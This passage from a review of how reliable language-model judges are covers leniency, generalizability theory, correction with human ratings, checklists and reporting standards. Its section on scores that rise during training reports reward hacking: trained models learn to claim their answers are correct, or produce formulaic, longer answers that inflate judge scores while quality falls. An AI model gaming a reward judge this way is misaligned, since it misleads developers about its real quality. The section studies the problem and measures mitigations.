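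Examples helped GPT-5 mainly on the best drawings. With 30 scored drawings in the prompt, five for each score, its accuracy rose from 22% to 52% on drawings that deserved a 5, but only from 35% to 41% on those that deserved a 0. The researchers also removed the medical language to test whether it made the model cautious, but this made the scores worse, and accuracy on the best drawings fell to 5%.

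### What raises or lowers the level

A missing reference answer can raise scores. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer and grade questions from Taiwanese national exams. With full rubrics, the six judges were nearly interchangeable, and each judge's average score differed from the group average by no more than 0.012 of full marks. The judges always gave blank answer sheets zero and gave the official answers 99% of the marks.

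Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 questions and had the judges grade the same answers again:

| What the judge received with the question | Agreement among judges (ICC) | Rise in scores, as a share of full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria, levels and official answer | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 0.016 |
| Nothing else | 0.628 | 0.074 |

Removing the criteria and levels made almost no difference. Removing the official answer as well raised scores by 0.074 of full marks, or about 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 5. A judge without the official answer has to work out the solution itself, and it may accept a wrong answer that reads well. Consistent with this, the judges still separated good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but much less on questions where they needed the official answer. They also took marks off the official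 answers, whose average fell to 0.957.

No human marked these exams, so the higher scores can be called inflated only relative to the scores given with the full rubric. Exam questions also tend to have definite answers. Level descriptions may matter more for judging clarity or style, which have no official answer. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, for example, some scores rose without them.

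Hiding which model wrote a text makes judges only slightly less lenient on average. In the payment study, Wang and colleagues repeated the scoring with the models' names replaced by labels such as "Expert 1", and the judges' average leniency fell from 0.46 to 0.43 points. Hiding the names had a larger effect on how judges scored their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own text 0.77 points above the other judges' average when names were shown, and 0.56 points above when they were hidden. GPT-5.1 scored its own text below the other judges' average in both conditions. Lin found no sign that judges given full rubrics favoured answers from their own model family.

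How severely a judge scores can depend as much on the subject and the format as on which judge is used. Individual judges' severity changed by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores between the Portuguese and the English essays. The essays, rubrics and human raters also differed, so language isn't the only possible cause. Sunkavalli asked for a single overall score instead of five competency scores on some of the Portuguese essays, and this alone changed judges' severity by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 changed no judge's average score by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

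Human graders can also differ in how strict they are. Abdoli and colleagues found that their Egyptian graders were more lenient than their Iraqi ones. A judge that applied the same standard to both dialects would therefore look harsher on the Egyptian answers.

### Scores that rise during training

Scores become inflated in a different way when developers use them as the reward for training a model, a method called reinforcement learning. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), too much of this training usually leads to over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while the actual quality eventually falls.

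A simple model in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how this happens:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

The bias depends on the answer. Suppose a judge adds half a point to any answer that ends with a claim to be complete and correct. If 10% of a chatbot's answers end this way before training, the judge's scores are only 0.05 points too high on average, and a comparison with human scores would hardly reveal it. Training on the judge's scores rewards this claim, and if all the answers come to include it, the average score rises by 0.45 points even though the answers are no better.

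In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model learned to claim that its answers were correct. Its average rubric score was 0.83, but this fell to 0.42 when a judge graded the responses again with an instruction not to reward such claims alone. The stricter instruction may also have made the judge harsher in general, so the claims may not account for the whole difference.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with eight billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a second experiment with science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5%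 to about 46%.

Ordinary leniency can't explain this, because the curve of a judge that always scored 20 points too high would still rise and fall with the other judge's. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might also change as the answers change. But the trained model's answers had become more uniform and formulaic, which suggests that the model had learned tricks that work on many questions.

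The researchers left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step so that no single trick would work every time. Leaving out half raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science questions, and narrowed the gap between the two judges from 37 to 30 points.

A better training judge helps more. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that a model had newly learned to satisfy and measured the share for which three stronger judges all refused credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

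But the rubric itself can be flawed. Even when the model was trained with the better judge, strong judges preferred its answers to the untrained model's only if they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and less concise. The rubric mostly rewarded the presence of specific content, so a longer answer could gain points even as it got worse in other ways.

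Both of these experiments used stronger judges in place of people, so they don't directly show that human ratings stay flat while a judge's scores rise. Using stronger judges is reasonable for the medical and science questions, where each of the three agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. For an aspect such as clarity, a developer would need people to rate answers from before and after training without knowing which are which, because human ratings of the earlier answers alone can't reveal a habit the model acquired later.

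## How many judges, runs and human ratings does a trustworthy score need?

A developer with money to spare can run the same judge again, reword the rubric, add another judge, or pay people to score more answers. Each option reduces a different error, so the best choice depends on which error is largest. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in 1972 for educational tests. A developer can use it to measure each error separately and then predict how well another design would work.

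### Splitting the variance of a score

In this method, several judges score the same texts several times, and the researcher splits the variance of the scores among the texts, judges, runs and their combinations. The researcher then divides each error variance by the number of judges or runs that a planned design would average.

The variances below come from Sunkavalli's audit, in which 12 judges scored the Portuguese essays. They are for the total score, out of 1,000.

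| Source | Variance | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% | Essays on some topics get higher scores |
| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% | Judges agree that some essays on a topic are better |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% | Some judges are harsher overall |
| Judge and topic | 245 | 1.0% | A judge is harsher on certain topics |
| Judge and essay | 3,471 | 14.3% | Judges disagree about which essays are better |
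| Run | 1,877 | 7.8% | A judge's score changes on a repeat |

Suppose a school compares essays on one topic and wants scores that would hold up if it had picked a different judge from the same pool. The essay variance is then the signal, and the last four rows are error. Dependability is the share of the variance that is signal:

dependability = V(essay) / [V(essay) + V(error)]

V(error) = [V(judge) + V(judge and topic) + V(judge and essay)] / judges + V(run) / (judges × runs per judge)

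With one judge and one run, the error variance is 4,048 + 245 + 3,471 + 1,877, or 9,641, and dependability is 13,716/23,357, or 0.59. The same formula predicts other designs:

| Design | Calls per essay | Typical error, in points | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 1 run | 1 | 98 | 0.59 |
| 1 judge, 10 runs | 10 | 89 | 0.63 |
| 3 judges, 1 run each | 3 | 57 | 0.81 |
| 5 judges, 1 run each | 5 | 44 | 0.88 |
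| 10 judges, 1 run each | 10 | 31 | 0.93 |

Running one judge ten times barely helps, because repetition reduces only the smallest of the three large errors. Even unlimited runs would raise dependability to only 0.64. Three different judges run once each do better than one judge run ten times.

If the school only ranks the essays, a judge's severity doesn't count as error, as in the consistency ICC. The reliability of one judge and one run is then 13,716/(13,716 + 3,471 + 1,877), or 0.72. Researchers call this figure the generalizability coefficient.

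Dependability, like the ICC, is lower when the texts vary less. If the essay variance were half as large, it would fall to 0.42 for one judge and 0.78 for five. The total score averages out some of the error in the five competency scores, so a developer who reports aspects separately needs a separate analysis for each one.

### Repeatable scores can still be wrong

Dependability measures whether other judges would give similar scores, not whether the scores are correct. The essay variance of 13,716 includes any bias that the 12 judges share.

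A judge looks even more reliable when it is compared with its own repeat runs. Nine of Sunkavalli's 12 judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge had a larger typical error against trained raters than a second human rater did. On set 7, its error was 3.54 points, while the two humans differed by 1.88.

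Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found a similar gap when ranking SummEval's summarization systems on one aspect. Expanding the design from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation with the experts (Kendall's tau) rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, and it stopped improving before the largest design.

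### Wordings, judges and runs

The essay audit's variance table covers only one wording of the rubric. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) adds wording as a source of error. In its example, three models score 120 short answers by English learners from 0 to 5, using four wordings of one rubric and five runs of each. The data are simulated, so they illustrate the method but can't show how large real judges' errors are.

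| Wordings × judges × runs | Calls per answer | Reliability for ranking | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Repeating only one model with one wording would have given a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.93 between runs. That figure leaves out the errors from the choice of model and wording. With those errors included, the reliability for ranking is 0.74. For a total of four calls, using two judges and two wordings is better than using one judge and four wordings.

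The coefficients also depend on how far the developer wants to generalize. If the same three models will always score the answers, and nobody claims that other models would agree, their particular preferences no longer count as error. The reliability of the 4 × 3 × 1 design then rises from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher number supports only the narrower claim that the scores reproduce the opinion of these three models.

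Kishore also built a bias toward longer answers into the simulated judges. Each additional 9.5 words or so raised an answer's score by 0.23 points relative to the human score. The bias made the answers look more different from each other, which the analysis counted as signal, so reliability didn't fall. The judges' combined scores still correlated with the human mean at 0.88, and their average was almost exactly right. Only a direct comparison of the errors with answer length revealed the problem.

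Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied the method to real judgments to find how precisely a test measures the average rate of safe responses. Three judges decided whether 141 chatbot responses were safe, with five wordings of the instructions and eight runs. Differences between the judges' averages accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the measured rate, and disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. Random variation between runs contributed less than 0.5%, because it largely cancels out over 141 responses.

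Using three wordings, three judges and one run cut the standard error by 49%, but took nine calls per response instead of one. Using all five wordings and eight runs took 120 calls per response and reduced the error by only a further 5%.

Confidence intervals that ignore the choice of judge are too narrow. In two of Messing's applications, the usual standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than one that included other sources of error. With more responses, the usual interval shrinks but the error from choosing a harsh or lenient judge stays the same size, so the interval becomes more likely to miss the true value.

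Three judges are enough to show that the choice of judge affects scores, but far too few to measure how much. In Kishore's simulation, the variance between judges is 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Forecasts that depend on this variance are equally uncertain. Wordings are easier to add than judges, and Kishore recommends using six to ten and having two experts check that they mean the same thing.

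### One text or the person who wrote it

The number of texts also matters if the score is meant to describe the writer. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), 30 college students each wrote two stories and two emails in Chinese. Two trained people and seven models scored the texts from 0 to 6.

For these particular stories, the reliability of a single rater's scores was 0.75 for a person and 0.54 for a model. When the scores were used to measure how well a student writes stories in general, reliability fell to 0.57 and 0.39, because students did better on some tasks than on others. With two raters and two tasks of each kind, reliability was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for models. Reliability differed little between task completion, delivery and language use, the three aspects scored.

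In one study, a panel of one person and two models was more reliable than a panel of three models. But the study had only two human raters. Its models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0, so the advantage may be smaller with current judges.

### More questions can't replace more judges

Chatbot developers usually want to know which of two systems is better, so the system takes the place of the essay. A judge may have a taste for one system's style, and that preference affects every answer the system writes. Averaging over more questions doesn't remove it. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability therefore approaches a limit:

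limit = V(system) / [V(system) + V(system and judge)]

Anand measured this limit with 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each), scored on a general rubric from 0 to 5. One panel had six current judges. A larger panel also included a deliberately weak judge, an old one, and a second copy of a judge already in the panel. The values in the "judges needed" columns are calculated for 30 questions and three runs.

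| Questions | Limit, six judges | Judges needed for 0.80 | Limit, nine judges | Judges needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.80 | 5 | 0.60 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 | 3 | 0.71 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.92 | 1 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Questions chosen to separate systems | 0.93 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |

On MT-Bench, the reliability limit for the six judges is 0.798, so a single judge can't reach 0.80 no matter how many questions are used. The table also shows how much the answer depends on which judges a developer would consider using. If a study doesn't name that pool, readers can interpret its reliability figure in very different ways.

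Repeating a run was never the best use of calls on MT-Bench. The best split of 120 calls per system was 30 questions, four judges and one run. With 1,080 calls per system, it was 108 questions, ten judges and one run.

The scoring instructions can matter as much as the number of judges. When Anand replaced the general rubric with MT-Bench's own prompt, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding, the limit rose from 0.62 to 0.80 on matched material, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. Anand made all three changes together, so it isn't clear which one helped.

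Anand also calculated the smallest difference between two systems that a test can reliably detect. With 30 questions, one judge and one run, it was 0.58 to 1.24 points on the 0-to-5 scale, depending on the questions. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points. All 17 published improvements on MT-Bench were smaller than the 0.54 points detectable with its full set of 80 questions.

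These thresholds come from the nine-judge panel and the general rubric, so they are probably too high for a good current judge with MT-Bench's own prompt. They also treat a judge's preference for a system as an error. A smaller difference is enough to show that a system scores higher with one particular judge, but that result is weak evidence of the system's quality.

A developer could save money by having a cheap judge score every answer and sending only the doubtful ones to a more expensive judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this with Jev, the model that returns probabilities and no text, as the first judge. Language-model judges cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev. But even when the researchers chose the cutoff for "doubtful" after seeing the results, accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points higher than the best single judge's, because the second judge tended to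 repeat the first one's errors.

### Correcting scores with human ratings

Adding judges makes the average depend less on how harsh any one judge is, but only human scores can show whether the whole panel is too harsh or too lenient. People score a sample of the texts that the judge has scored, and the developer uses the differences to correct the judge's other scores. There are three common ways to make this correction.

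- **Mean offset** subtracts the difference between the two averages from every score.
- **Linear equating** also stretches or shrinks the scores so that they are as spread out as the human ones: corrected score = human mean + (human SD / judge SD) × (judge's score − judge's mean), where SD is the standard deviation.
- **Equipercentile mapping** replaces each score with the human score of the same rank. A judge's score that is higher than 80% of its scores becomes the human score that is higher than 80% of the human scores.

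Suppose human ratings of a sample of answers average 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the judge's scores for the same answers average 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A judge's score of 4.7 becomes 3.9 with the mean offset and 4.4 with linear equating.

Sunkavalli tested the methods on the Portuguese essays, using 100 human-scored essays to set the correction and 400 others to test it. The error column is an average over the judges. The other two columns show the shares of all essays that Nova Lite, a harsh judge, would wrongly fail and wrongly pass at a pass mark of 600.

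| Correction | Typical error, in points | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile mapping | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Correcting the judges' scores by the mean offset prevents most wrongful failures, but still leaves 26% of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. On one English essay set, uncorrected judges wrongly failed 11% to 86% of the essays, compared with 4% for a trained human rater.

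A program that gave every essay the average human score would have a typical error of about 180 points, which is the standard deviation of the human scores. The uncorrected judges do worse than this program, and the corrected judges do only somewhat better. Errors in the human scores account for part of the remaining gap between the judges' scores and the human scores.

The poor result of equipercentile mapping, which Sunkavalli attributes to overfitting, has a simpler explanation. The judges' scores correlate with the human scores at about 0.52 on average, so any method that makes the judge's scores as spread out as the human ones leaves a typical error of 180 × √[2 × (1 − 0.52)], or about 176 points. A least-squares line, which pulls uncertain scores towards the average, would leave 180 × √(1 − 0.52²), or about 154. The audit's "linear equating" therefore seems to have been a least-squares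 line. Such a line gives the smallest average error but produces few very high or very low scores. If the extremes matter, textbook linear equating may be the better choice despite its larger error.

### How many human ratings?

A mean offset doesn't need many human scores. In the audit, the typical error was 167 points with 10 human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A simple formula reproduces these figures:

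typical error with n human-scored texts = typical error with unlimited texts × √(1 + 1/n)

The offset itself is less certain than this suggests, which matters when a developer reports averages. If the differences between judge and human scores on a scale from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% margin of error for the offset is about 0.4 points with 25 texts, 0.2 with 100 and 0.1 with 400. A developer who wants to show that a new chatbot is 0.1 points better in absolute terms therefore needs hundreds of human ratings for each aspect.

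Checking agreement between judge and human scores also takes more texts than people often expect. With 30 texts, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.79, which narrows to about 0.46 to 0.71 with 100 texts.

Collecting one human rating for each of 100 texts usually gives a better estimate of the judge's offset than collecting four for each of 25 texts, because the judge's errors differ from text to text. Several people should share the rating, or the correction will reproduce one person's severity. Some texts need ratings from two or more people so that agreement between them can be measured.

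Human-scored answers can also go into the prompt as examples. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch gave Gemini 3 Flash five graded answers for its yes-or-no decisions about chemistry exams. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. Of the 819 decisions, 54 improved and 32 got worse, so a judge given examples still needs to be checked on new texts.

### Twenty essays to detect a new version

A correction becomes out of date when the provider changes the model. To detect a change, researchers can have the old and new versions score the same essays, then use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce. This requires no new human ratings, only saved scores from the old version, because the provider may withdraw that version.

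With 20 essays, Sunkavalli's test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts described in the previous section, and it gave a false alarm 4% to 6% of the time. Detecting the fifth shift, 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, took about 100 essays. If the score differences between versions on individual essays have a standard deviation of 80 points, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of 18 points, so a shift of 19 is hard to tell from chance. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 8 points.

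A developer who finds a shift can use the same human-scored essays to correct the new version's scores. In a simulation of the change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, correcting each version separately with 100 essays reduced the false decline of 133 points to almost zero on average. For a single school, the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of cases.

### Checklists instead of levels

Some of these errors may come from the scale, since a judge has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. A checklist replaces the levels with yes-or-no questions and counts the yeses. A checklist for detail in the answers about autumn leaves could cover whether each answer mentions shorter days, the breakdown of the green pigment, the yellow and orange pigments already in the leaf, and the red pigments that some trees make. Answer A would get four points, answer B one and answer C none.

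The checklist is easy to apply, but it changes what the score measures. Answer C scored 4 for detail under the original rubric, which counted any specific information. The checklist counts only relevant facts, so it combines detail with relevance. Somebody also has to write a new checklist for each question.

Judges can agree closely on such questions. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software specifications, nine model judgments of each criterion had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84. A single judgment agreed with a human reviewer about as well as two reviewers agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.75. Using the majority of the nine judgments raised agreement with each reviewer by only about one percentage point.

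Such figures don't prove that checklists are better than graded scales, because it is easier to match one of two answers than one of several levels. In *Autorubric*, the judge matched the reference label on 87% of the yes-or-no decisions about factual accuracy, far more often than on any graded aspect. But kappa was 0.64 for factual accuracy, while quadratically weighted kappa was 0.72 for naturalness, a graded aspect. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against ranking types of criteria by figures like these.

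In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared checklists with graded scores on the same texts. They tested five models with several grading methods on four collections of texts that experts had scored. In the basic method, they gave the model the experts' rubric and asked for one overall score in a single call. For two collections, they also asked about each required item in a separate call and added up the results. The table shows the average error as a share of the scale, so 0.12 is about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

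| Judge | Biology answers, one score | Biology answers, checklist | DNA orders, one score | DNA orders, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |

On the biology answers, the checklist helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, but there were only 48 answers, and the confidence intervals overlap for every model. On the second collection, in which AI agents tried to order DNA through a company's software, the checklist increased the error for all five models.

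Splitting the rubric into weighted subcriteria increased the error for every model on both school essays and responses to harmful requests. Having a model rewrite the rubric made little difference on the essays for most models, but raised the error on the harmful requests from 0.10–0.15 to at least 0.44.

The RAND report's main figure for the single rubric is an improvement of 9 to 25 percentage points, but this compares larger or newer models with weaker judges that also used a single rubric, so it reflects the choice of model more than the choice of method. The direct comparisons in the table are better evidence. They support the modest conclusion that, with a capable model, it makes sense to start with the experts' rubric and add complexity only if a test shows that it helps. The models are now old, and the judges gave one overall score in every test, so the results don't show whether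 a checklist separates aspects better.

In a pilot by Anand, a checklist was about four times worse than a rubric from 0 to 5 at separating chatbots, though the test had only one judge and five systems. Comparing two answers directly worked far better and raised the limit for a single judge to 0.99. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so each pair needs two calls, one in each order. A comparison also shows only which answer is better, so both could still be poor.

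### Item response models

An item response model keeps the 1-to-5 scores but drops the assumption that the steps between them are equal. The version in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* estimates a quality value for each text and a threshold for each score:

P(score of k or more) = 1 / [1 + exp(−a × (quality − threshold for k))]

The value a measures how sharply the judge distinguishes texts near a threshold. If a is 2 and the thresholds for a 4 and a 5 are 0.5 and 2.0, a text with a quality of 1.0 has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4 but only a 12% chance of a 5. Because the thresholds are far apart, a 4 covers a large range of quality, which a simple average would not show.

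The model in that paper estimates separate thresholds for each version of a prompt, so it can distinguish a change in the judge's standards from a difference between texts. The researchers call a judge acceptable if at least 70% of the variance in the estimated quality values reflects differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates. But without human scores, "quality" is only what the judge's own scores have in common. The model can't estimate a threshold for a level that the judge never uses.

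Schmidt and colleagues used an item response model for the calibration across search queries described in the second section. Their judge answered five yes-or-no questions about each document, from whether the topic is related to whether the treatment is thorough, and the model used the answers to put the rankings for all queries on one scale. The answers alone would have left many documents tied. The method depends on questions that become steadily harder to satisfy, which are natural for a document's usefulness but may be difficult to write for its clarity.

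### What a study should report

Anand checked 227 papers that compare systems with a language-model judge. About 91% named the judge, but only 46% reported any measure of uncertainty, and 20% stated whether they had run the evaluation more than once. Agreement statistics need the details listed in the second section. To show how far the scores generalize, a study should also report:

- **The pool of judges.** Readers need to know whether the conclusion covers only the judges in the study or similar ones too, because this decides which differences count as error.
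- **The design and the size of each error.** This means the number of texts, judges, wordings and runs, and the variance from each source with a confidence interval. Kishore recommends stating both coefficients, one for ranking and one for absolute scores.
- **The exact set-up.** This includes all prompts, the model versions, the dates and the temperature. It also includes whether repeated calls were really new. In Anand's study, the software at first returned stored copies for 99.8% of repeated calls, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.
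- **The correction.** The study should describe who scored the human sample, how the researchers chose the texts, and the error before and after correction on texts outside that sample. If the scores decide who passes, it should give the shares wrongly passed and wrongly failed.
- **Tests for likely biases.** At a minimum, researchers can check whether the judge's errors grow with the length of the answer, since reliability and agreement can both be high when they do.
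- **The plan for new versions.** The study should say which texts the judge will score again, how often, and how large a shift would trigger a new correction.

A small pilot can supply most of these figures. For one aspect, scoring 100 answers with four judges, three wordings and two runs takes 2,400 calls. If the two runs hardly differ, the developer can drop the second and spend the money on another judge or more human ratings.
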